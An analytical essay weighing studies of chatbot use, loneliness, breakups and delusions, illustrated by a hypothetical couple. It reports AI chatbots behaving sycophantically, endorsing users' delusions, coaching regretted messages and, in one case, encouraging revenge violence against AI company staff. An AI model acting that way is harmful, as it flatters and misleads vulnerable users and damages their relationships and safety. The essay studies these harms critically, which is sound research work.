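Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months, as Hedrih (2026) describes in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Of 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four rounds and 466 completed three. Participants reported how often in the past four months they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as company or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. In each round, between 26 and 30 per cent reported social use, so the survey, unlike most research on AI companions, included many non-users.

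People who felt more isolated in one survey round tended to use chatbots more four months later. After they increased their use, they tended to feel more isolated in the following round. This pattern is consistent with lonely people turning to chatbots for company and then becoming lonelier.

On a broader measure, social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but heavier use did not predict a further loss of connection. Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which a chatbot would hardly change in four months. That may well be right, but the result for isolation could also be due to chance, since Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

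The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots deserves more confidence, because it appeared with both measures. It also makes simpler studies harder to interpret, because heavy users will on average be lonelier than other people whether or not chatbots affect them.

Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, including breakups. After a breakup, people tended to feel less socially connected four months later, but they did not use chatbots more. This is some evidence against the idea that breakups drive people to chatbots. It doesn't help Nora's side much, because she began using her chatbot while the marriage was failing, not after it ended. Folk and Dunn treated breakups as an outside stress to account for, not a possible result of chatbot use. But their survey could be used for a first test of whether people who use chatbots socially in one round are more likely to report a breakup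 in the next.

Four months is a long interval between survey rounds for this subject. Nora left less than six months after her first evening with the chatbot, so she might have appeared in only one round in between. Anyone who felt isolated in April and turned to a chatbot in May would report both in the same round, and the survey wouldn't show which came first.

### A year with Character.AI

On Character.AI, people talk to invented personalities, including friends, therapists and romantic partners. A team mostly from Stanford surveyed 1,182 American users of the platform and questioned 439 of them again about twelve months later (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, *Living with AI Companions*, September 2026). The team measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how readily they confided in them. Well-being was the average of six ratings from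 1 to 7, on matters such as life satisfaction and loneliness.

People who used the chatbots more intensively at the follow-up had lower well-being, even after adjusting for their well-being a year earlier. They also spent less time with other people in person, which was itself associated with lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with people and leaves the user worse off.

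Their estimates are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. A person one standard deviation above average in intensity was 0.17 standard deviations below average in time with others. Each standard deviation of time with others went with 0.14 of well-being. Multiplying the two gives the size of the displacement route:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

That is about 0.03 points on the seven-point scale. This average could hide larger losses for a few people, but it is a very small amount of unhappiness compared with what stories of ruined marriages describe.

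It is doubtful that even this small link reflects displacement, meaning a fall in the time a person spends with others, mainly because of when Zhang and colleagues measured that time. The first survey did not ask about it, so nobody knows whether it fell. The second asked how much time people had spent with others and with chatbots in the past week. A woman who sees nobody for days because she works from home may talk to a chatbot as a result, and her answers would look the same as if the chatbot had displaced other people. Folk and Dunn's finding that isolated people go on to use chatbots more is a good reason to take that possibility seriously.

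Unhappiness could also explain the pattern, because unhappy people see their friends less and may chat with Character.AI more. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for earlier well-being when they estimated later well-being, but not when they estimated time with others.

A further check replaced each person's chatbot use at the follow-up with simulated values for some point during the year, based on a mix of their answers to the two surveys. Chatbot use was still linked to lower well-being in every mix, but the link weakened as the first survey's answers got more weight. This makes it less likely that the result depends entirely on measuring use and well-being on the same day. The check can't show whether people spent less time with others.

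The part of the study most like a cohort study is the link between use at the start and well-being a year later. Once Zhang and colleagues accounted for use at the follow-up, the direct link was −0.03 and indistinguishable from zero. That doesn't prove that early use is harmless, because the adjustment removes any harm that comes from carrying on. People who began as intensive users tended to remain so, with a coefficient of 0.42, and intensity at the follow-up had a coefficient of −0.08 for well-being. Adding the two routes gives

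−0.03 + (0.42 × −0.08) ≈ −0.06.

So if two people started with the same well-being, but one used the chatbot one standard deviation more intensively, that person's well-being was about 0.06 standard deviations lower at the end of the year. But with only two surveys, Zhang and colleagues could not fit a random-intercept model. Some of their respondents will be like Ada, who happened to answer the first survey in a good month. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes earlier research from the same laboratory in which people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. People often have few friends for years, and this could keep both their chatbot use and their unhappiness high throughout.

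### The 743 who did not come back

Nearly two-thirds of the first group (743 people) did not complete the follow-up, mainly because about 700 people had stopped using Prolific, the website through which Zhang and colleagues recruited them, so the team could not contact them. Intensive chatbot users and people with high well-being were less likely to return, while single people were more likely to.

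Losing so many people could distort the result in either direction. If some heavy users made new friends and no longer had time for paid surveys, those who remained would be the lonelier ones, and chatbots would look worse than they are. If others got so absorbed in their chatbots that they stopped answering, the worst cases would be missing, and chatbots would look safer than they are.

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this. They estimated how likely each person was to return, partly from how many Prolific tasks that person had completed before, and included the estimate in their equations. This is sensible, and the number of completed tasks is a good choice because it strongly predicts who returns and probably has little to do with chatbots. But as they acknowledge, the method can't show what happened to people after they dropped out.

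Dropout also makes the averages misleading. Mean life satisfaction was 4.99 among all 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned for the second a year later. Happier people were less likely to return, so the average could have fallen even if nobody's satisfaction had changed.

Every participant used Character.AI at the start, so the study compares heavier users with lighter ones, not with people who never used it. By the follow-up, 108 of the 439 had stopped. Zhang and colleagues counted their use as zero and found much the same pattern when they excluded this group. Those 108 are a poor substitute for people who never used it, because they chose to quit, and some may have done so after meeting someone.

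### Asking both partners

About 700 of the Character.AI users (59 per cent) were in a romantic relationship when they joined. Zhang and colleagues used relationship status only as a background characteristic and do not report how many of those relationships ended. They point out that when someone gives time to a chatbot instead of a partner, the partner loses company too. They surveyed only the users, so they could not measure that loss.

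A survey by the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University and the Institute for Family Studies deals directly with relationships, and the OECD monitor's entry on AI romances is based on its findings. It covered 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married, according to KSL's *Secret soulmates*. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports that the use of AI romantic companions was linked to "an increased likelihood that couples will break up or divorce". But everyone surveyed was still in a relationship, so the survey cannot have counted breakups among these couples and at most measured how likely a breakup seemed. Only one partner in each couple was surveyed. Because the survey measured AI use and relationship stability at the same time, it also cannot rule out that unstable relationships led people to use AI companions.

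No study appears to have followed both partners in a group of couples, recorded their chatbot use and counted the separations. Researchers already follow couples for other purposes, often with the actor–partner model. *Dyadic examination of rumination and depressive symptoms in Chinese heterogeneous young couples* explains that it treats the couple, not the individual, as the unit of analysis. *Narratives About COVID Challenges in Mexican American Couples* applies it to satisfaction with the relationship. For Felix, with S for satisfaction and U for chatbot use, the equation over time would be

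S(Felix, later) = r × S(Felix, now) + p × U(Felix, now) + q × U(Nora, now) + other influences.

Nora has a matching equation. The actor effect, p, is the effect of Felix's own chatbot use on his satisfaction, and the partner effect, q, is the effect of Nora's use on his satisfaction. Felix never used a chatbot, so any effect on him must come through q, which researchers cannot estimate by surveying only users. A separation is one outcome for both partners, so researchers would estimate its probability from both of their earlier answers.

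Such a study would have to begin before users asked a chatbot for advice. If someone had asked Nora in December whether she was thinking of leaving, her answer would have been better evidence than anything she or Felix could say in July. Researchers could then compare her with wives who were equally unhappy, had thought about leaving just as often and never consulted a chatbot. They would also need to ask who else each partner confided in, because a wife who never used a chatbot may have a sister who offered her a place to stay.

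The partners would have to answer separately and in confidence. In the *Secret Soulmates* survey, 69 per cent of those with AI companions said it was important that their partner never learned the full extent of their use. A husband's estimate of his wife's chatbot use may therefore be worthless, and a careless researcher could cause a breakup by revealing how much she uses it. Presenting the project as a study of technology and daily life would reduce that risk.

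The number of couples needed would depend on how large an effect the researchers wanted to detect. If 10 per cent of troubled marriages ended each year without chatbot advice and 15 per cent did with it, about 700 couples in each group would give researchers a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If the rise were only from 10 to 12 per cent, they would need about 3,800 in each. If as many couples dropped out as in the Character.AI study, each group would have to start with 1,900 to finish with 700. Couples who separate are also especially likely to drop out, because they move or lose interest in a survey about a marriage that is over. Enrolling both partners helps, because either one can report the separation.

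Studying estrangement would require the same design with a parent and an adult child, recruited while they are still speaking. That is harder, because the two usually live apart and the child may not want a parent involved in any study.

For couples, short monthly questionnaires would suit the pace of events better than surveys four or twelve months apart. In Nora's case, they would have recorded that she was using a chatbot in February and was unhappier in March, but not what she told it about Felix or what it replied.

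## What can chat logs show about cause?

A chat log is the stored text of a user's conversations with a chatbot. If Nora exported hers, Felix could read everything she told the chatbot about him over some 150 evenings, and everything it replied, without either of them having to rely on memory. Logs are therefore the best evidence of what a chatbot did, but they are weaker evidence of what it caused because they cannot show what would have happened without it.

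### Nineteen harmed users and 1.5 million conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Some had answered a call for volunteers, others came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred some whose stories they had investigated. The team therefore knows some of the outcomes. One person began planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing, another decided to tell space agencies about a way to see into the future, and one died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

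The team did not compare these 19 people with users who came to no harm. A language model labelled every message using 28 codes, and it found sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages. That would help to explain the harm only if the figure were lower for unharmed users, and it may not be. For example, one of the codes counted as sycophancy is summarising what the user has just said. The chatbots did this in 36 per cent of their messages to these 19 people, but they might do it for anyone. The presence of delusional thinking in every log also means little, because the team excluded logs that appeared to contain none.

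In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed a far broader sample, 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The data came from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used language models to rate whether each conversation could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments with Claude's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions and actions to Claude.

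The risk of false beliefs was severe in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or fewer than one in a thousand. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

Because this sample includes ordinary conversations, it can show how common a pattern is. But Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation on its own and rarely learned what the user did next. A woman who asked Claude about her husband and left him a few days later would look the same in their data as one who asked the same question and stayed.

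### Messages that users regretted sending

Sharma and colleagues did find some conversations in which a user reported the consequences. In about 720 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.048 per cent), the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in some of these the user had acted on it. In about 270 (0.018 per cent), the user had taken an action that seemed to conflict with their own values, and often regretted it.

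In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it at once, and the results often included rejection, blocking or a worse conflict. The group is illustrative, not a count of every such case. Sharma and colleagues quote phrases such as "it wasn't me", but these come from a summary written by a language model, and its quotations are not verbatim, so perhaps nobody typed those exact words.

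The chatbot's part in these cases is unusually direct, since its wording reached the other person, but the wording may not have caused the damage. An ex-partner who blocked a user over a message Claude wrote might also have blocked them over one the user wrote alone. Searching for regret also selects for bad outcomes, because it misses users whose messages led to a reconciliation. If 5,000 people in the sample sent such messages and 50 regretted it, the rate of regret would be 1 per cent, and people who write to their exes without help may well regret it more often.

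Many harms, however, would leave no trace in the logs. Nora could read a reply, pack her bags and never tell the chatbot. Most users who acted on a false belief went on believing it, so they expressed no regret. Sharma and colleagues therefore consider their rates a likely minimum. That is reasonable if the labels are correct. But if an event occurs in 18 of every 100,000 conversations, a classifier that wrongly flags another 18 will double the measured rate.

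Some labels also require information that the model rating the conversations didn't have. The possible false beliefs were most often about what a third person thought or felt. If Claude had told Nora that Felix was emotionally neglecting her, the model could not have checked whether this was true, since it had only her account of him.

### What the order of messages proves

Felix blames the chatbot for phrases such as "emotional neglect", and a search of the log would show whether Nora or the chatbot used that phrase first. If Nora typed it first, in January, the chatbot did not introduce it into their conversations. If it first appeared in one of the chatbot's replies and she repeated it two days later, she probably got it from the chatbot, although she might have heard it from her sister that week.

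The order of messages in a chat log can rule out a causal claim more easily than it can prove one. If Nora wrote on the first evening that she had already signed a lease, no later reply can have caused her decision to leave. A log can also show when a belief appeared. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre told Live Science that a patient's delusion about her dead brother arose only during a night of chatbot use. But even if Nora first mentioned leaving just after the chatbot suggested it, she may already have been thinking about it for a year.

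Even the order of messages in a log can mislead. ChatGPT lets users edit a message or ask for a different reply, and it stores the alternatives as branches. Moore and colleagues kept one branch of each conversation to get a single thread. Suppose Nora asks whether Felix is selfish, gets a balanced answer, and requests a new one four times until the chatbot agrees that he is. In the single thread, the chatbot calls Felix selfish as soon as she asks. The team also left out messages that are hidden from users but can affect the replies.

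### Do romantic messages keep people talking?

Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This doesn't by itself show that chatbots keep people talking by flirting with them. The researchers suggest this as a possibility, but in their conclusion they go further and state that such themes "promoted extremely long conversations".

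Their calculation doesn't establish that. For each message, they used the equation

log(messages remaining) = b₀ + b₁ × (1 if the message is romantic, 0 if not) + b₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error.

The last adjustment is meant to account for the fact that a message near the start has more to follow it than one near the end, but it doesn't account for differences in conversation length. A romantic message halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 after it, while an unromantic one halfway through a conversation of 100 has 50. So b₁ mostly measures whether romantic messages occur in longer conversations, rather than whether they make conversations longer.

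Romantic talk might occur in long conversations for several other reasons. It may take 200 messages before anyone writes "I love you", so short conversations would end before any romance appears. This would be reverse causation, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that romantic talk could result from heavy use. Loneliness could confound the result by making people both more romantic towards a chatbot and slower to log off. The purpose of the conversation matters too, because someone who just wants a recipe won't flirt or stay for 500 messages.

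Attached users may also organise their conversations differently. Several participants worried about losing "their" chatbot and devised rituals to preserve its personality from one conversation to the next. A person with that fear has a good reason to continue one conversation instead of starting a new one each day. Their conversations would be longer even if they spent no more time with the chatbot.

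Differences between people could also produce the result, since the equation does not compare each user with themselves. Two of the 19 users supplied 48 per cent of all the messages, so their habits strongly affect the result. A better test would take conversations by the same user that reached 100 messages and check whether those with romance in the first 100 were more likely to reach 200. Even that test could mislead, because the user might have felt more romantic on evenings when they had more time to chat.

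Moore and colleagues also report that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. This is good evidence that the chatbots did not discourage romantic talk. It doesn't show who started it, because in a long romantic exchange almost every message follows another romantic one.

### Who influences whom?

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same 19 people's logs to estimate how much the user influenced the chatbot and how much the chatbot influenced the user. They wanted to find out whether the chatbot merely echoes the user's delusion or whether the echo also strengthens it, so that user and chatbot drive each other on.

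Their method builds on an idea called Granger causality. A chatbot "Granger-causes" what a user writes if its past messages help to predict the user's next message, even after accounting for the user's own past messages. Despite its name, Granger causality tests prediction, and Mehta and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient for showing influence.

A language model first labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. For the user's messages, the prediction is then

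log-odds of a delusional message = user's baseline + b₁ × z(chatbot) + b₂ × z(user).

The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are their logarithm. Each z is a running total of the influence of earlier delusional messages from that side. It fades as the conversation goes on:

new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + number of new delusional messages).

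The influence halves every ln(2)/λ turns, so a larger λ means it fades faster. A turn is one message by the side whose messages are being predicted. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages. The table gives the results for all four directions.

| Direction of influence | Strength (b) | Half-life in turns | Average influence across the logs (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
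| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User's earlier messages on the user's later ones | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

By these estimates, if neither side has recently sent a delusional message, a typical participant's next message has a 5 per cent chance of endorsing a delusion. One delusional reply from the chatbot raises that chance to about 8 per cent. One delusional message from the user raises the chance of a delusional reply from about 7 to 21 per cent. The user's effect on the chatbot is therefore stronger at first, but it fades faster, and after about two turns the chatbot's effect on the user is larger.

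Predictions were clearly worse when the model left out the chatbot's influence on the user (χ² = 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). This is evidence against the simplest version of the echo account, in which the user's earlier messages contain everything useful for predicting the next one. However, three things could still produce this result even if the chatbot didn't influence what the user believes.

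One problem is that an unmeasured cause can make a chatbot's reply appear to influence the user's next message. A man who has been thinking about time travel all day may type only "go on". His message endorses nothing, but the chatbot continues the earlier discussion and endorses his ideas. If he then writes that he has visited the future, the chatbot's reply will have predicted that claim because it showed the topic of the conversation more clearly than "go on" did, even if his own preoccupation led him to make the claim.

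Labelling errors have a similar effect. The equations treat the labels as correct, but people confirmed only 67 per cent of the labels that marked users' messages as delusional. If the labelling model misses a user's delusional message but flags the chatbot's response to it, the chatbot will seem to have started the delusional exchange when the user did.

The labels are also not fully independent of each other, because the model labeled each message using the three messages before it. This is sensible, since whether a user's reply of "exactly" endorses a delusion depends on what the chatbot has just written. But it means that some of the link between the labels on user messages and those on chatbot messages comes from the labeling method.

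Other assumptions could hide influence. The equations reset every z to zero at the start of a new conversation, and half of the conversations in these logs had 14 messages or fewer. If a woman ends one conversation convinced that her chatbot is alive and starts another the next morning still believing it, her belief counts as part of her baseline. The equations can detect changes over a few messages but not the slow change over several months that Felix thinks he saw in Nora.

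The chatbot's influence on itself had the largest average effect, and this result needs the least caution. The mechanism is known, because a chatbot generates each reply from the earlier text of the conversation, including its own. Researchers can also test this influence by removing an old reply from a log and letting the chatbot answer again, which they can't do with the user. Mehta and colleagues conclude that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether it avoids endorsing one.

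All of these estimates come from 19 people who had severe delusional episodes. They leave out users who, for example, didn't believe a chatbot that told them they had discovered a new kind of mathematics. The chatbot's average influence on users in general may therefore be much smaller.

### When fiction looks like belief

To check their labels, Moore and colleagues had people label 560 messages, three to each message. The language model agreed with the majority on 77.9 per cent of them. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is

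(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance).

Chance would have produced agreement on about 49 per cent of these messages. Correcting for that gives a kappa of 0.566, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The people agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.613 on a related measure, so part of the problem is that the task is hard.

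The model's errors were mostly messages it flagged and people didn't. Half of the 560 messages were ones the model had already flagged for the code in question, and the team drew the other 280 at random. The model flagged 49 of those 280, and people disagreed with 30 of these flags. It missed only six messages that people would have flagged. A count based on the model's labels would have been almost twice as high as one based on people's.

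Role-play is particularly hard to label. The team revised its instructions several times to help the model tell fiction from sincere statements, but still found mistakes. For example, the model flagged a passage about blowing up "fake worlds for fun" as encouraging violence.

Better instructions can't fully solve this, because the same words can mean different things at different times. One participant began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. "Are you trapped in there?" could be a line of dialogue in the first week and a sincere question in the tenth, and a model given only the three previous messages may be unable to distinguish the two. If it labels the early fiction as belief, the delusion will seem to have started weeks before it did, possibly before the chatbot had said anything to encourage it.

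These problems affect one of the most alarming results. According to a summary by Moore and colleagues, when users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in 33.3 per cent of cases and discouraged violence in 16.7 per cent. The body of the paper gives 17 per cent for encouragement, probably because someone copied the discouragement figure by mistake.

Even the 33.3 per cent figure is uncertain, because people checked all 82 of the users' violent messages but not all the chatbots' replies. When they reviewed ten messages that the model had flagged as encouraging violence, they confirmed three. If the same proportion of the flags behind this figure were correct, the rate would be about 10 per cent, although flags that follow a violent message may be more reliable than most. Only two of the 19 participants sent five or more violent messages, so the rate mainly describes how chatbots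 responded to very few people. The confirmed cases are still serious. In one, a user wanted to kill employees of an AI company, and the chatbot told him to try to resurrect his AI girlfriend first and then take revenge if he still wanted to.

### Three wrong flags out of four

Errors matter even more when researchers search for something rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, the figure Bergson and colleagues compared with their own. That would be 560,000 of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly at the time. OpenAI also estimates that 0.15 per cent show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which its definitions connect with neglect of real-world relationships.

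Such a number could be far from the truth. Suppose that 0.02 per cent of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detection system catches 80 per cent of them (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of everyone else (its false-positive rate). Among a million users, it would flag 160 of the 200 real cases and about 500 of the 999,800 other users. The total is about 660, or 0.066 per cent, which is close to OpenAI's estimate, but about three in four of those flags would be wrong.

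The system would produce more false flags than correct ones even though it is right about 9,995 of every 10,000 unaffected users, because unaffected users so heavily outnumber the real cases. Quite different combinations of numbers would lead to almost the same published figure.

| Users who really show signs | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Users flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
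| 0% | – | 0.07% | 0.07% | 100% |
| 0.02% | 80% | 0.05% | 0.066% | 76% |
| 0.08% | 80% | 0.006% | 0.07% | 9% |
| 0.13% | 50% | 0.005% | 0.07% | 7% |

The true figure could therefore be well below 0.07 per cent or nearly twice as high. OpenAI acknowledges the problem, comparing it to testing for a rare disease, and warns that its estimates "may change materially". But it gives no sensitivity or false-positive rate for its system, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table is closest. It could help by publishing the share of flagged users whose messages clinicians agreed were worrying. Estimating the missed cases would be harder, because clinicians would have to read a great many ordinary conversations to find a few.

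False positives can also make heavy use look linked to psychosis when it isn't. Suppose a system checks every message and wrongly flags one in 200,000. Someone who sends 100 messages a week has a 0.05 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged that week, while someone who sends 2,000 has a 1 per cent chance. Heavy users would then seem about 20 times as likely to be psychotic, even if nobody was. Any company that compares light and heavy users should first check that its system's error rate per user is equally low for both groups.

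OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer estimate. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the share were still 0.07 per cent, that would be about 630,000 people a week. But OpenAI has changed ChatGPT since its earlier estimate, and it warned then that future measurements may not be comparable. The estimate also doesn't show cause, since it can include people who were ill long before they used ChatGPT.

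### Who has the logs?

Chatbot companies have far more logs than anyone else and decide who may study them. Outsiders depend on logs that users donate, which is why Moore's team had logs from 19 people, while Sharma's team, which had access to a company's data, had 1.5 million conversations. Even at OpenAI, the small group that reviews disturbing messages can't keep up with them, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

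Company researchers don't necessarily hide bad news. Sharma and colleagues reported two findings that don't flatter Anthropic. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, and such conversations seemed to become more common after May 2025 among those that users rated. The researchers also published their instructions to the classifier. But nobody outside the company can check whether users really sent the 50 or so regretted messages.

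In their summary, Moore and colleagues call on companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. The borderline cases would be especially valuable for judging cause, because researchers could compare people who became deluded with people who had equally long and strange conversations and didn't. Removing names is not enough to protect people, because their life stories can identify them. One solution is to license access, as Stanford does for DelusionEval, a dataset connected with Moore's paper. Stanford requires recipients to protect the data and to report any risk that someone could be identified.

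Independent researchers can also ask patients, rather than companies, for chat logs. UCSF (2026) described a plan with Stanford University to collect logs from people with mental illness and compare them with the patients' psychiatric histories and treatment records. The study was due to begin in 2026, and no results appear to be public yet.

Linking chat logs to hospital notes would fill gaps in both. Hospital notes may leave out the chatbot's replies, and a log doesn't include a diagnosis, a change of medication or the date a doctor first noticed symptoms. With both, researchers could check whether a patient stopped sleeping before or after the long conversations began. They could also compare patients who got worse with patients who used chatbots just as much and stayed stable, which neither Moore's data nor Sharma's allows.

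The plan will still include only patients who agree to hand over their logs. Someone who believes a chatbot is spying on them may refuse, and so may someone embarrassed by what they wrote. The plan also won't cover couples like Nora and Felix, because no clinic records the week a marriage began to fail.

Sarma, one of the researchers, hopes to find markers in the logs that predict a crisis, so that companies can restrict access or alert a child's parents. A marker can predict a crisis without causing it. If patients who send hundreds of messages at four in the morning are often hospitalized within a week, a company could treat that pattern as a warning, whether the chatbot is keeping them awake or they are already manic.

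## What have randomized experiments established?

To learn whether chatting with a chatbot at four in the morning brings on mania or is only a sign of it, a researcher would have to decide who uses the chatbot instead of observing who does. Random assignment removes confounding because people who sleep badly or have failing marriages should end up in each group in roughly equal numbers. It also removes reverse causation because nothing that happens to people after they are assigned can affect which group they are in.

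Several teams have run randomized experiments since 2025. None tried to cause delusions or divorce, so their results concern milder outcomes, such as how right people feel after a quarrel or how lonely they are two weeks later.

### Affirmed or told they were wrong

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each quarrel, the forum's voters had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Some participants read a reply affirming what they had done, and the others read one that agreed with the voters.

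In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to affirm their conduct or disapprove of it. Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour.

| Experiment | People | Effect of affirmation on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
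|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 points (62% higher) | −1.34 points (28% lower) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 points (43% higher) | −1.04 points (21% lower) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 points (25% higher) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received disapproval, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received affirmation. Writing a letter is a little closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, though a letter in an imagined quarrel has no real recipient.

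The effects in a real quarrel were much smaller, especially on willingness to repair. This is as expected, because people know far more about their own quarrels than a few lines from a chatbot can change. Still, half a point on a seven-point scale is a large effect for one short conversation, and Nora had about 150 such conversations.

Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from a human made a detectable difference to either rating. So if Nora had consulted her sister instead and received the same affirming replies, they would probably have had much the same effect. The difference would then lie in how often each of them affirms her. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 chatbots affirmed people's actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. On 2,000 forum posts whose writers voters had judged to be in the wrong, the chatbots affirmed the writer in 51 per cent of cases.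 But a sister who has never liked Felix may affirm Nora more than any chatbot would.

### The study that found no extra blame

A different team tested nearly the same question with 1,099 people and found no effect. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which set out several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than users of the neutral one did, and were no less able to take that person's perspective.

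The size of Ibrahim's study doesn't explain this. In the live chats of Cheng and colleagues, the effect on conviction was about d = 0.6, judging by its confidence interval. Here d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. If Ibrahim's 1,099 participants were split evenly between two chatbots, the study would almost certainly have detected an effect half as large.

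The studies probably conflict mostly because one compared affirmation with disapproval and the other compared it with neutrality. Suppose people rate how much they were in the right at 5.2 after an affirming conversation, 5.0 after a neutral one and 4.2 after a disapproving one. The first study would find a difference of 1.0 and the second only 0.2, even though neither team made a mistake and people responded the same way in both studies.

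Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group. They explain that readers often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval, which would make a neutral chatbot's effect similar to a sycophantic one's. The percentages in the table imply self-ratings of about 5.3, 5.1 and 5.2 in the three experiments for people who received affirmation, and about 3.3, 3.6 and 4.2 for those who received disapproval. The effect therefore shrank from one experiment to the next almost entirely because disapproval had less influence. This suggests that much of the measured effect may come from disapproval lowering people's confidence rather than affirmation raising it, but the evidence is weak because the third experiment used different quarrels.

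On that reading, sycophantic chatbots can still be blamed. If neutral replies leave people as sure of themselves as flattering ones do, removing the flattery would achieve little, and only a chatbot that pushes back would lead more people to apologise. Felix can cite the experiments to claim that a blunter chatbot would have made Nora more willing to reconcile with him, but not yet to claim that she would have been more willing with no chatbot at all.

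The two teams also asked different questions. Nora could become surer that she was right to be hurt without thinking any worse of Felix, and she could understand his side and still not want to apologise. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, but the larger study found no sign that people who read such replies forget the other person.

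One trial could settle the matter by including all three kinds of chatbot and a group that spends the same ten minutes thinking about the quarrel alone. Researchers would need to ask every participant both sets of questions, and how right they felt before the conversation as well as after it.

### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Most of these results come from a single conversation per person. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer trial with 1,364 Americans, recruited to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot held 12 conversations over three weeks on subjects such as relationships and everyday habits. All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions, and a second step removed any remaining praise from the neutral chatbot's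 replies.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale (d = 0.20). The team detected no difference in how much time the two groups spent with others (d = −0.03). Users of the sycophantic chatbot also came closer to treating it as equal to friends and family as a source of personal advice, by 0.37 points (d = 0.19).

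A difference of 0.19 points is small. It could arise if about one person in five in the sycophantic group gave a rating one point lower and everyone else answered as before, without anyone's marriage being in danger. Ibrahim and colleagues had also preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. They found no difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups on two of the main outcomes, how well people felt that other humans understood them and how open they were to being wrong. The difference in social satisfaction held up after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.022), so it is worth taking seriously, but another team should repeat the result before anyone relies on it.

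The researchers think that the sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied with their social lives by raising their standard for feeling understood. People who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41 per cent of the drop in satisfaction. This part of the argument is weaker than the rest because the experiment randomized which chatbot people used, but not how well understood they felt. For example, a woman whose husband has stopped listening to her would report both a small gap and an unsatisfying social life, whichever chatbot she used.

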